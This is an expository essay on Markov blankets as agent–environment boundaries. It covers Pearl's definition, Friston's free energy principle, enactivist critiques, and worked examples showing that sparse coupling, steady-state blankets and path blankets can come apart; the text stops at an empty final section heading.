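# Markov blankets as the boundary between an agent and its environment, with their links to information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics

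## What a Markov blanket is, and the other ideas needed

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it statistically independent of those on the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s while working on programs that reason with uncertain information. A program that has the values of the blanket around a variable can ignore all other variables when estimating it.

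The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues later gave the idea a second use, as a definition of where a thing ends and its surroundings begin. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) applied it to living systems from single cells upwards, and argued that an organism's statistical boundary need not coincide with its skin or membrane. In *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019) linked it to information geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions, and to stochastic thermodynamics, which deals with heat and irreversibility in small, fluctuating systems. A statistical definition of a boundary could in principle also apply to things with no visible surface, such as an insect colony or a piece of software.

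### Conditional independence

Suppose that two neighbours, Ana and Ben, drive home along the same road, which is busy on half of all days. Each has an 80 per cent chance of being late on busy days and a 20 per cent chance on quiet days, and only the traffic links their arrival times. Learning that Ben is late raises the chance that Ana is late from 50 to 68 per cent, because his lateness is evidence that the road was busy. If we already know that the road was busy, Ana's chance of being late is 80 per cent whether or not Ben is late. The two arrival times are statistically dependent, but they are independent given the state of the road.

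Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, give the exact condition. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for every value z that has some probability of occurring,

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z).

An equivalent form is p(x | y, z) = p(x | z), so once z is known, learning y does not change the probability of x.

Learning about a shared effect can also make two independent causes dependent. Suppose a car fails to start exactly when its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each fault has a one-in-ten chance, independently of the other. Before anyone tries the car, knowing the fuel level doesn't change the chance of a flat battery. Once the car has failed to start, that chance rises to about 53 per cent, and if the tank then turns out to be full, the battery must be flat. The definition of a Markov blanket has to allow for dependence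 that arises this way.

### Pearl's Markov blanket and the minimal blanket

Pearl worked with directed graphs in which each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its children are the nodes its arrows point to. For Pearl and colleagues, a Markov blanket of a node is any set of other nodes whose values, once known, make it independent of all the rest. The node's parents, its children and its children's other parents always form one such set, which can be found from the graph alone. Later writers usually cite Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, for the definition.

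Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate the rule with a graph of seven nodes. Node 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7. Node 4 is another parent of those children (their text has "parents' children" here, a slip for the children's other parent). The blanket of node 5 is therefore {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, and only node 1 lies outside it. Write b for the values of those five nodes together, and x₁ and x₅ for the values of nodes 1 and 5. Then

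p(x₅ | x₁, b) = p(x₅ | b).

This set is enough because it blocks every route from node 5 to node 1. A route that leaves through a parent stops there because the parent's value is known, just as knowing about the traffic cut the link between Ana and Ben. A route that goes through a child to the child's own effects stops at the child for the same reason. The remaining kind of route goes down to a child and back up to that child's other parent. Knowing the child opens this route, as the failed start connected the battery with the fuel, so the blanket must include the other parent to close it. Otherwise, more distant facts would matter. For example, a petrol receipt from yesterday makes a full tank likely, so once the car has failed to start, the receipt also makes a flat battery more likely.

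A Markov blanket may include unnecessary variables. For instance, all the other variables in a system form a trivial blanket around any one of them. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, define the Markov boundary as a blanket with no proper subset that is also a blanket. If every combination of values has nonzero probability, the boundary is unique. Otherwise there may be several. For example, a thermometer reading in Celsius and the same reading in Fahrenheit carry identical information, so a boundary may contain either one but not both.

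Usage varies. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) and *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) use "Markov blanket" only for the minimal screening set. From here on, "Markov blanket" means any screening set, and "Markov boundary" means the minimal one. The difference matters when someone proposes a blanket as the edge of a thing, because a system has many blankets in the wider sense.

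Friston's group changes the picture in one respect. Instead of a single node and everything else, they divide all the variables into three groups: external states η, blanket states b and internal states μ. (The blanket states divide further, into sensory and active ones.) The condition becomes

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give a small example with one variable in each group and a joint Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve in several dimensions. They specify it by its precision matrix, the inverse of the table of variances and covariances, with rows and columns in the order η, b, μ:

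| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| μ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For Gaussian variables, the zero entry for η and μ in the precision matrix is exactly the blanket condition. The two variables are still correlated when b is free to vary. Inverting the matrix gives each of them a variance of 0.75 and the pair a covariance of 0.25, so their correlation is one third. This correlation is entirely due to b and vanishes when b is fixed.

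### Random dynamics and steady state

There is no time in any of this so far, and a cell or an animal is constantly changing. The usual starting point for describing such change, in physics and in Friston's work alike, is the Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise.

Here x is the state of the whole system. The function f, called the flow, gives the direction and speed of change at each state. The noise represents fast random kicks that average to zero. Their covariance is 2Γ, so Γ sets their strength.

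Nobody can predict the exact path of such a system, but the probabilities follow a definite rule. Imagine thousands of copies, all starting from the same state and each receiving its own random kicks. They spread out into a cloud, and the density of the cloud at x is the probability density p(x). The Fokker–Planck equation describes how it changes:

dp/dt = ∇ · (Γ∇p − f p).

The first term on the right is the spreading caused by the noise, and the second is the transport of probability by the flow. The simplest case is a single variable drawn back towards zero, f(x) = −x, with Γ = 1. If every copy starts at x = 5, then after one unit of time the cloud is centred at about 1.84 and has a variance of about 0.86. After a long time the centre is at zero, the variance is 1, and the cloud stops changing because the inward pull exactly offsets the spreading.

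That condition is a steady state, in which the individual copies keep moving but the distribution over them doesn't change. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, take this to be what it means for a thing to exist over some period of time. They define a thing by conditional independences, which are properties of a probability distribution, so if the distribution kept changing, the thing might last only an instant.

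A steady state is not necessarily an equilibrium. The number of cars in each quarter of a busy roundabout may stay constant all morning while every car moves the same way round. An equilibrium has no such net movement. *Infinite variety of thermodynamic speed limits with general activities* (2024) defines a steady state as one in which the probability distribution does not change, and an equilibrium as one in which all the probability currents are zero. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) gives the matching condition on individual moves, called detailed balance. Transitions from any state x to any state x′ occur as often as transitions back, so a film of the system would look the same run in either direction. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) treats detailed balance as the more general test, which can take the form of zero current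 in heavily damped motion. A steady state that fails the test is called a nonequilibrium, or driven, steady state. Living things are the standard example, since they hold their temperature and chemistry roughly constant only by using up fuel.

Two variables are enough to show the difference. Let Γ = 1 and

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + c x₂ + noise,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ − c x₁ + noise.

The steady state is the same round Gaussian cloud, with variance 1 in each direction, whatever the value of c, so a snapshot of the cloud is not enough to tell whether c is zero. When c is zero, the system is at equilibrium. Otherwise, the copies circulate about the centre along rings of equal probability, and a film of them run backwards would show them circulating in the opposite direction.

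This circulating part is the solenoidal flow. Parr and colleagues write the flow of any system at steady state as a sum of two parts,

f(x) = Q∇ℑ(x) − Γ∇ℑ(x),

where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) is small where probability is high. The second part pulls the system towards its more probable states and balances the noise. The first runs around the contours of equal probability, and the matrix Q sets its strength. (When Q varies from place to place, the formula needs a correction term.) In the example, Q has entries c and −c off the diagonal. Driven steady states are not a special case: *Fluctuation Properties of Steady-State Langevin Systems* (2007) notes that most linear systems of this type break detailed balance.

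### Surprisal, divergence and variational free energy

The surprisal of x is ℑ(x) = −ln p(x). It is 0 for an event that is certain, about 0.69 for an event with probability 1/2, and about 4.6 for an event with probability 1/100. The term doesn't imply that anyone is surprised. Entropy is the average surprisal over a distribution. It is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and low when a few dominate, as in a system that keeps to a small range of states.

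The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same. It is not an ordinary distance, because the order matters. Between a 50–50 distribution and an 80–20 one the divergence is 0.22 in one direction and 0.19 in the other.

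Variational free energy combines surprisal and divergence. Suppose that the blanket state b is known and the external state η is not. Bayes' rule gives the correct distribution over external states, p(η | b), but this is often too hard to compute, so statisticians use a simpler distribution q(η) and try to bring it close. The free energy of q is

F = −ln p(b) + D(q(η) ‖ p(η | b)).

The divergence cannot be negative, so free energy is never smaller than the surprisal of the blanket states (F ≥ −ln p(b)). The two are equal when q is exactly right.

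The formula looks circular, because it contains the very distribution that was too hard to compute. But p(η | b) multiplied by p(b) is the joint probability p(η, b), so the two terms combine into

F = the average, under q, of ln q(η) − ln p(η, b).

Calculating F requires only q and the joint probability, which a model of the situation gives directly. We can therefore bring q closer to the right answer by adjusting it to lower F, without knowing that answer first.

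We can check this with the two neighbours. Let b be the fact that Ana is late, which has probability 0.5 and surprisal 0.69, and let η be the state of the road. Given that Ana is late, the correct probability of a busy road is 0.8. If q sets this probability to 0.5, the divergence is 0.22 and the free energy is 0.92. Changing it to 0.8 lowers the free energy to 0.69, the lowest value any q can give.

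Machine learning researchers call the negative of F the evidence lower bound. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) credits Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators with noticing that F has the same mathematical form as Helmholtz's free energy in thermodynamics, while Friston and colleagues trace the name "free energy" to Richard Feynman. Both accounts concern only the form, and Friston and colleagues state that F is not the free energy of statistical mechanics. The entropy in F is that of q, a distribution over external states, not that of the system's internal states. Minimising F raises the entropy of q and usually reduces the entropy of the internal states.

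### The free energy principle and active inference

The free energy principle is Friston's claim that a persisting system with a Markov blanket can be described as minimising variational free energy. In this description, the internal states represent a probability distribution q over the external states, and their changes can be read as approximate Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in light of evidence. Friston and colleagues present the principle as an account of what things must do if they exist. They compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, as a general description from which specific, testable models can follow. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) separates the principle's claim that systems whose parts interact over short distances should generally have a blanket from its claim that the internal states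 of such a system can be interpreted as inferring what lies outside.

Active inference describes perception and action as two ways of lowering free energy. For Kirchhoff and colleagues, perception corresponds to changes in internal states that reduce the divergence term, and action to changes in active states that reduce the surprisal term. An animal that is too cold can form a better estimate of how cold its surroundings are, or it can move into the sun. Active inference and the free energy principle usually appear together, but *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* develops active inference as a method for modelling behaviour without relying on that principle.

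## How a Markov blanket is used to mark the boundary of a living thing

### From Pearl's graph to an organism

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) took Pearl's Markov blanket, which surrounds a variable in a statistical model, and drew one around a physical thing. He considered a large collection of small parts, such as molecules, in which each part acts only on those close to it. Distant parts can then influence each other only through the parts between them. Friston took these intervening parts to be a Markov blanket, and argued that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act over short distances. A cell's surface, for example, lies between the molecules inside the cell and those outside.

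The arrows change meaning in this step. For Friston, an arrow from one state to another means that the first state appears in the equation for how the second changes. Loops, which never occur in Pearl's graphs, are expected here because an organism and its surroundings constantly act on each other.

Friston then splits the blanket into two parts. The sensory states s are the blanket states that external states act on directly, and the active states a are the rest. Internal states act directly on active states but not on sensory ones. As equations of motion, the rule is

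dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a) + noise

ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a) + noise

da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ) + noise

dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ) + noise.

Internal states μ do not appear in the first two equations, and external states η do not appear in the last two. Internal and external states can therefore affect each other only through the blanket. Influence can still travel in a loop, from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external ones. Friston likens this loop to the cycle of perception and action.

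The rule also keeps any blanket state from being a common effect of the inside and the outside, which would link the two just as the failed start linked the battery and the fuel. Pearl's construction avoids this by adding a child's other parents to the blanket, and Friston's by ruling out such shared children. However, a rule about equations of motion differs from conditional independence at steady state, and researchers later disputed whether one guarantees the other.

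In a cell, Friston assigns the sensory states to the membrane and the active states to structures such as the actin filaments, protein fibres beneath the membrane that help the cell keep its shape and move. A chemical in the surroundings can act on the membrane directly, but can affect the filaments only through it. Processes deeper in the cell drive the filaments, which push on the membrane and so change what the cell encounters next. *Multiscale integration*, by Ramstead and colleagues, instead identifies the cell's blanket with its outer membrane.

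For the brain, Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the sense organs as sensory states and the muscles and other effectors as active states. Light changes the receptors in the eye, the receptors change activity in the brain, the brain changes the tension in the eye muscles, and the eye turns towards something else. This blanket surrounds the nervous system rather than the whole animal, so the stomach and liver count as external states.

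Neither example fits the rule perfectly. A cell's interior makes the proteins of its own membrane, so internal states affect the part that is supposed to be sensory. A heavy load stretches a muscle from outside, so external states affect the part that is supposed to be active. The muscle example is easier to fix, because we can count the muscle's length as a sensory state and the force it generates as an active one. The fix for the membrane example depends on time scales. Friston requires the make-up of the blanket to change slowly compared with the states themselves, and a cell's set of receptors is more or less fixed over a few seconds.

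The same requirement leads Friston to deny that a candle flame has a Markov blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. A living cell also replaces its molecules, but more slowly. On this account, the difference between a cell and a flame is how quickly their molecules are replaced, and Friston doesn't specify how slow the replacement must be for a blanket to exist.

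### Blankets at every scale, and beyond the skin

Kirchhoff and colleagues turned this partition into a general account of living boundaries, which starts from the claim that every living system has a Markov blanket. They argue that without one, nothing would distinguish a cell from its surroundings, so a cell whose blanket breaks down ceases to exist. This argument is based on what it means to be a distinct thing rather than on measurements of conditional independence in cells, and it would apply equally well to anything else that we can tell apart from its surroundings.

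They also claim that blankets nest inside one another, from organelles through cells, organs and animals to social groups and ecosystems. Which states count as internal then depends on the scale. A liver cell's neighbours are external states for that cell but internal states for the whole animal. At the larger scale, entire cells, each with its own blanket, serve as internal, sensory and active states. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that a collection forms a larger unit only if its slow collective behaviour constrains the fast behaviour of its members, as a heartbeat constrains each muscle cell in the heart.

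They apply the same scheme within the brain's hierarchy, where each level's environment is the level below it. The predictions a level sends down are its active states, and the prediction errors it receives from below are its sensory states. They acknowledge that they have not shown how nested blankets would arise from simpler parts, and leave that to separate simulations.

Kirchhoff and colleagues claim that an organism's blanket need not coincide with its skin or membrane. Their main example is the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped by tiny hairs on its abdomen. As the insect uses up the oxygen in a bubble, more diffuses in from the water. They count the bubbles as part of the insect's blanket because it could not minimise its free energy without them. But the insect could not live without the oxygen in the pond either, and the pond is not part of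 its boundary, so being necessary for survival is not enough to make something part of the blanket.

The definition of a blanket suggests a better test, which is whether the pond's oxygen level still helps predict the oxygen in the insect's tissues once we know the state of the bubble. If it doesn't, the bubble screens the insect off from the pond with respect to oxygen. The bubble might well pass this test, but the fact that the insect needs it to survive isn't enough to show that.

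Their other example, taken from Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), is a caterpillar turning into a butterfly. Inside the chrysalis, most of the caterpillar's body breaks down into undifferentiated cells, from which the butterfly forms. Clark disputes Jakob Hohwy's view that the mind ends at the sensory receptors and the spinal cord. He identifies the organism with the whole life cycle rather than with any one of its bodies. Kirchhoff and colleagues accordingly describe a succession of blankets. It is hard to see what steady state these could all belong to, unless it is that of the entire life cycle, which each insect goes through only once.

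### Pendulums and pebbles

A definition this general also covers things that are not alive. Kirchhoff and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using two pendulum clocks that hang from one movable beam. Each pendulum's swing shifts the beam slightly, which nudges the other pendulum, and in time the two synchronise. Clamping the beam prevents this. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat one pendulum as internal, the other as external and the beam as the blanket. Because each pendulum's motion carries information about the other's, we can describe each as inferring what the other is doing.

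A rigid beam responds to both pendulums, which Friston's rule excludes. If we know the total push on the beam and the push from one pendulum, we can work out the push from the other, so knowing how the beam moves makes the pendulums statistically dependent instead of separating them. Kirchhoff and colleagues associate active states with position and sensory states with velocity, and admit that this stretches both terms. A slightly flexible beam is a better candidate for a Markov blanket. The end near the internal pendulum is an active state, the end near the external pendulum is a sensory state, and the two ends act on each other. This arrangement satisfies the rule, although it is clearly not alive.

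*Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) suggests that a pebble also has a Markov blanket. It treats the pebble's surface molecules as sensory states, the molecules just beneath as active states and the rest as internal states, the same layout as Friston's membrane and actin filaments. If everything with a blanket can be described as minimising free energy, so can the pebble.

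Friston anticipated this in 2013, noting that a system can have many blankets and asking whether lifelike behaviour would then be everywhere. He tentatively answered that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, meaning that the blankets' states stay within a narrow range. However, he pointed out that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He suggested that living things, unlike the stone, keep moving through different states while returning to a limited set of them, and that solenoidal flow might account for this. But solenoidal flow also occurs in non-living systems, such as the two-variable system described earlier, whose copies circle the centre indefinitely.

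van Es and Kirchhoff go through several other ways of separating pebbles from organisms, and find that none of them works:

- **Active states.** A pebble affects the water around it and the movement of neighbouring pebbles, so it has active states too.
- **Varied internal states.** Friston proposed in 2019 to separate active from inert things by their "information length", which van Es and Kirchhoff explain roughly as how much the internal states vary. A single pebble scores low, but a whole shingle beach, with many different pebbles responding to waves and weather, could score as high as a bacterium. The measure also gives only a difference of degree.
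- **A nonequilibrium steady state.** A pebble needs no supply of energy to remain a pebble, so this does exclude it. However, other lifeless systems have such steady states, and organisms have them only approximately.

### Adding a model of the future

Kirchhoff and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. The pendulums engage only in the mere kind, in which the states of two coupled systems come to carry information about each other. Adaptive active inference requires a generative model of how external states cause sensory ones, and this model must extend into the future. A system with such a model can compare courses of action and take the one with the lowest expected free energy, meaning the free energy it would expect to have if it took that course.

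For example, an animal that cannot swim cannot safely jump into a river to find out what would happen. It has to predict the danger and avoid the water. Pendulums that could act on predictions in this way could leave their beam and look for others whose tiny movements revealed more distant pendulums.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese give a more detailed version in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). They divide the value of an action into an instrumental part, which is higher when the expected observations match what the system prefers, and an epistemic part, which is higher when the action would remove more uncertainty. They illustrate this with a 2020 simulation by Tschantz and colleagues. The agent, modelled on a bacterium looking for food, could either run straight ahead or tumble into a new direction. It tumbled as long as it had more to learn by tumbling, and ran when it expected running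 to take it towards food. Such agents moved at least some way up the food gradient.

In this reply, only the forward-looking model distinguishes an animal from a pendulum, since both have blankets. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that a blanket alone does not make a system autonomous, but they try to link the blanket to the model by arguing that a model covering several time scales needs nested blankets. Even if that is right, nested blankets are not sufficient for such a model, because a shingle beach has them (each pebble has its own blanket) and does not plan.

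They also describe the pendulums as tied to the here and now, because each state depends only on the one before. In Friston's framework, this is also true of animals, so it cannot distinguish them from pendulums. The equation dx/dt = f(x) + noise makes every system's next step depend only on its present state, which in an animal includes its memories and expectations. If animals differ from pendulums here, it is because of what their internal states encode.

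Having a forward-looking model may not distinguish living things from nonliving ones. The simulated agent compares future actions but is not alive. Kirchhoff and colleagues use the sea squirt, which digests its own brain after settling on a suitable spot, as an example of an organism whose condition has become predictable, like a pendulum's, but the settled sea squirt is still alive.

Bacteria are also hard to classify. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes them as tumbling more often when conditions get worse, a simple strategy that need not involve comparing imagined futures. Pezzulo and Levin accept that a model can be only implicit in an organism's body and behaviour, and Kirchhoff and colleagues likewise count a fish's physiology as a model of the water it lives in. If an implicit model is enough, adaptive active inference could be nearly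 as common as Markov blankets, but if the system has to compare options explicitly, some of the simplest organisms may not qualify.

### Adding self-production

van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the ability to adjust one's relation to the environment is only a feature of autonomous systems, and does not define them. For a definition they turn to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind back to the way organisms produce and maintain themselves. It defines autonomy by two properties. One process enables another if it helps to keep the other going. A network has operational closure if every member both supports another member in this way and receives such support from one. The network is precarious if its processes would run down without that support.

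If process A enables B, B enables C, and C enables A, the three form a closed network. If E enables A but nothing in the network enables E, then E remains outside, however much A depends on it. In a cell, metabolism supplies the material for the membrane, the membrane allows control over what enters and leaves, and this controlled exchange sustains both metabolism and the membrane. For a pebble, van Es and Kirchhoff list flowing water, harder objects in the surroundings, transport and abrasion as the processes. The water moves the pebble and the movement wears it down, but abrasion enables none of the other processes, so they don't form a closed network.

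This distinguishes the cell from the pebble, but it may not distinguish living things from lifeless ones. In a candle flame, heat vaporises the wax, the vapour feeds the burning, and the burning produces the heat. If any of these stops, so do the others. The flame therefore appears to be both closed and precarious, yet Friston denies that it has a blanket. The pebble has a blanket but is not closed. Closure and Markov blankets thus seem to apply to different sets of things.

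van Es and Kirchhoff also try to express closure in terms of blankets. They give each process its own blanket, and place another around the whole network. One process enables another when its active states keep the other's sensory states within their usual range. They find several problems with this translation. Two coupled systems may disrupt each other instead of helping each other, and enabling may go in only one direction, whereas coupling is mutual. The translation also implies that if one process fails, the processes it supports will fail in turn, until the whole network collapses, although real organisms often have alternatives. In the end they claim to capture only "a limited version of autonomy". A blanket specifies which direct influences are absent, whereas closure depends on what the existing influences achieve, so it is not surprising that one does not reduce easily to the other.

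### The enactivists' objections

Some enactivists have doubts about this merger. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, object to identifying operational closure with a Markov blanket. Closure concerns how processes sustain each other, and a closed network can still be open to many outside influences. On their view, a cell's membrane is one of the processes in the network, not an edge around it. Other processes that keep an organism distinct from its environment, such as shivering or the CRISPR system that bacteria use against viruses, take place well inside it. They also point out that an organism produces its membrane, while Friston's models include a Markov blanket by assumption.

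Their most direct challenge to the blanket is a list of influences that they say cross an organism's boundary without statistical mediation. The list includes osmosis, temperature changes, DNA transfer between bacteria, ionising radiation and gravity. Osmosis is a weaker example, because the water passes through the membrane, so a sufficiently detailed description of the membrane might still screen off the outside. Radiation is a stronger one, because it can damage DNA while leaving the membrane unchanged. The list also includes insects that breathe from trapped air bubbles. Kirchhoff and colleagues use the same kind of case to show that a blanket can extend beyond the body. Neither side checks whether the bubble makes the inside and the outside conditionally independent.

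Di Paolo and colleagues call these boundary problems a challenge that further work might resolve, partly because the two camps draw the line between internal and external differently. They consider the conflict over steady states more serious and call it an incompatibility. In enactive theory, an organism adapts by changing how it relates to the world, as when an infant learns to walk or an adult learns to drive. Such changes can alter the laws that govern the system and even the variables needed to describe it, whereas a steady state has a fixed probability distribution.

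Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese reply in *The Problem of Meaning* that a system which balances exploring against pursuing its goals never settles permanently into one pattern, so it can depend on its history. They also treat the blanket as an idealisation. A real organism may temporarily violate the blanket condition yet conform to it on average, much as a real gas only approximately obeys the ideal gas law.

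This is a reasonable defence of the blanket as a modelling tool, but it weakens the case for using the blanket to define where an organism ends. They do not specify how large or long a violation can be before the boundary is in the wrong place, and they describe their own blanket-based account of closure as informal. Di Paolo and colleagues had anticipated a similar defence of the steady state, and argued that it requires a theory of when the approximation holds. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss Kathryn Nave's related point that, because organisms constantly replace their material, a scientist has to know how an organism is organised before deciding which states make up its blanket.

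### Nested blankets in recent work

Researchers have continued to use nested blankets despite these objections. Pezzulo and Levin want engineers of machine intelligence to borrow from how living things are organised, and their design principles include autonomy at multiple scales. They draw one blanket around each cell and another around the organism the cells make up, and suggest that colonies and social groups could have blankets too. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being*, also from 2026, extends the nesting to an organism's relationships and ecological surroundings, and repeats that a blanket need not coincide with a biological membrane.

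In Pezzulo and Levin's account, self-organisation and self-maintenance create the boundary, and the Markov blanket describes it statistically, which is a more modest role than Kirchhoff and colleagues gave it. This fits the enactivists' point that organisms produce their own boundaries, and leaves the explanation of how they do so to biology. Pezzulo and Levin's treatment of cancer shows why the scale of the description matters. They interpret the disease as a breakdown of coordination across the organism, in which the affected cells still pursue their own goals, but on a smaller scale.

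## Three conditions that share the name Markov blanket

Researchers have used the name "Markov blanket" for three different properties. Friston's 2013 argument starts from the first, a rule about which states act on which, and moves to the second, a claim about statistical independence. Later papers added a third, which concerns whole histories rather than single moments.

### The three definitions

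Sparse coupling is a property of the equations of motion. Write f_η and f_μ for the parts of the flow that move the external and internal states. Sparse coupling means that μ does not appear in f_η and η does not appear in f_μ:

∂f_η/∂μ = 0 and ∂f_μ/∂η = 0.

Friston's rule for sensory and active states is stricter, because it also keeps any blanket state from responding directly to both sides.

A steady-state blanket is a property of the long-run distribution. At any single moment t,

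p(η_t, μ_t | b_t) = p(η_t | b_t) p(μ_t | b_t).

Lancelot Da Costa's thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) still defines a Markov blanket this way. For Gaussian variables, the condition is equivalent to a zero in the precision matrix.

A path blanket is a property of histories. Write η[0,T] for the whole course of the external states from time 0 to time T, and likewise for the others. Then

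p(η[0,T], μ[0,T] | b[0,T]) = p(η[0,T] | b[0,T]) p(μ[0,T] | b[0,T]).

We could test for a steady-state blanket using snapshots of many copies of the system, each taken at a random moment. Testing for a path blanket would require recordings of the system over time. Testing for sparse coupling would require the system's equations, or experiments in which we perturb one variable and observe which others respond.

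Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that researchers had changed the definition of a Markov blanket without saying so. Friston's 2013 paper defined the blanket by a rule about the flow, while later papers, including the one by Parr and colleagues, defined it as a conditional independence at steady state. Friston claimed in 2019 that the rule implies the independence, but Biehl and colleagues showed that it does not.

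### A worked example

The following system has one variable in each group. It has sparse coupling but no steady-state blanket.

dη/dt = −η + 2b + noise

db/dt = −b + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + b + noise

The three noises are independent, and each has variance 2 per unit of time, so Γ = 1. We can picture b as the flow of a stream and η and μ as the levels of two ponds it feeds, all measured as deviations from their averages. The ponds slowly drain, and neither affects the stream or the other pond. The system even satisfies Friston's stricter rule, because b doesn't respond to η or μ.

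At steady state the variances and covariances stay constant, which is enough to find them. Random kicks raise the variance of b at a rate of 2, and the pull towards zero lowers it at twice its current value, so it settles at 1. The covariance of η and b grows at a rate of 2 because b feeds η, and shrinks at twice its current value, so it also settles at 1. The same reasoning gives the remaining entries:

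| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| μ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

To condition on the present value of b, we subtract the part of each variance and covariance that b accounts for. The covariance of η and μ falls from 1 to 1 − (1 × 0.5)/1 = 0.5. Their variances fall to 3 − 1 = 2 and 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The remaining correlation, called the partial correlation, is 0.5/√(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32. The correlation was about 0.47 before conditioning, so the present state of the blanket explains only some of it.

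The rest comes from the stream's past flow. Each pond's level depends on m, a weighted total of that flow, with weight e^(−u) for the flow u units of time ago, so older flow counts for less. Then η equals 2m plus noise, and μ equals m plus noise, where the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. Given the present flow, m still has a variance of 0.25, and because both ponds depend on m, their levels have a covariance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

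The system has a path blanket because the whole history of b determines m, leaving only the two independent noise terms.

Even a short record removes most of the dependence. If our record of b goes back t units of time, the remaining covariance is 0.5e^(−2t). The partial correlation is about 0.06 with a record of one unit and 0.001 with a record of three. The remaining dependence comes from the state of the ponds when the record began, which is why Friston and colleagues' path formula conditions on the initial states as well as on the blanket's path.

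### When one condition holds without the others

Biehl and colleagues gave numerical counterexamples in both directions. In the first, each of Friston's four groups has one variable, and every influence that his rule permits has the same strength, −2/3. Given the sensory and active states, the internal and external states still have a partial correlation of about 0.15. In the second, internal and external states influence each other directly, which the rule forbids, but with a strength (about −0.08) chosen to make the steady-state blanket exact.

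We can do the same with the ponds. Suppose that the level of the second pond now acts directly on the first:

dη/dt = −η + 2b − (2/3)μ + noise.

The direct influence adds −0.5 to the covariance of η and μ given b, which exactly cancels the 0.5 from the stream's past. Snapshots of the system would therefore show a perfect Markov blanket, even though one side acts directly on the other.

A chain with symmetric couplings behaves differently:

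dη/dt = −η + 0.5b + noise

db/dt = −b + 0.5η + 0.5μ + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + 0.5b + noise

Here b influences both sides and both sides influence b, all with equal strength. When the couplings are symmetric and the noise is the same for every variable, the precision matrix is just the matrix of couplings with its signs reversed, divided by Γ:

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| b | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
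| μ | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

The zero between η and μ means that the steady-state blanket is exact.

However, this chain does not have a path blanket. Sakthivadivel (2026), in *The Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics of Markov Interacting Particles*, shows that a path blanket exists exactly when the log-probability of the blanket's path, given the external and internal paths, splits into one term that depends on the external path, another that depends on the internal path, and a constant. In the symmetric chain, the probability of b's path depends on the square of the total push that b receives from η and μ. Expanding the square gives a term containing the product ημ, which cannot be split. Given the whole path of b, η and μ have a correlation of about −0.10 at any moment far from the start and end of the record.

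The sign is negative for the same reason as in the example of the car that fails to start. We can roughly infer from the motion of b how hard η and μ are pushing together, so if one is pushing hard, the other probably is not. At a single moment, the symmetric chain avoids this problem because b's past influence on both sides makes them positively correlated, which cancels the negative correlation from their joint influence on b.

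| System | Sparse coupling | Steady-state blanket | Path blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ponds fed by a stream | yes | no (0.32) | yes |
| Ponds with a direct influence of −2/3 | no | yes | no (−0.30) |
| Symmetric chain | yes | yes | no (−0.10) |

The numbers in brackets are the correlations that remain between η and μ.

The symmetric chain is also a counterexample to a claim in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025), which mainly presents an algorithm for finding blankets in data. Beck and Ramstead let the boundary respond to both sides. They say that the path blanket follows from the absence of direct interaction, because a boundary whose path we have observed acts as a known driving force on two separate systems. This is true of the stream, which the ponds do not affect. But when both sides act on the boundary, its path is also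 evidence about what they did together.

Friston's stricter rule removes the problem because external states can then affect only the probability of the sensory path, and internal states only that of the active path. If the noises are independent and we know the initial states, the logarithm splits as Sakthivadivel's test requires. The weaker form of sparse coupling does not guarantee this split.

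### How common steady-state blankets are

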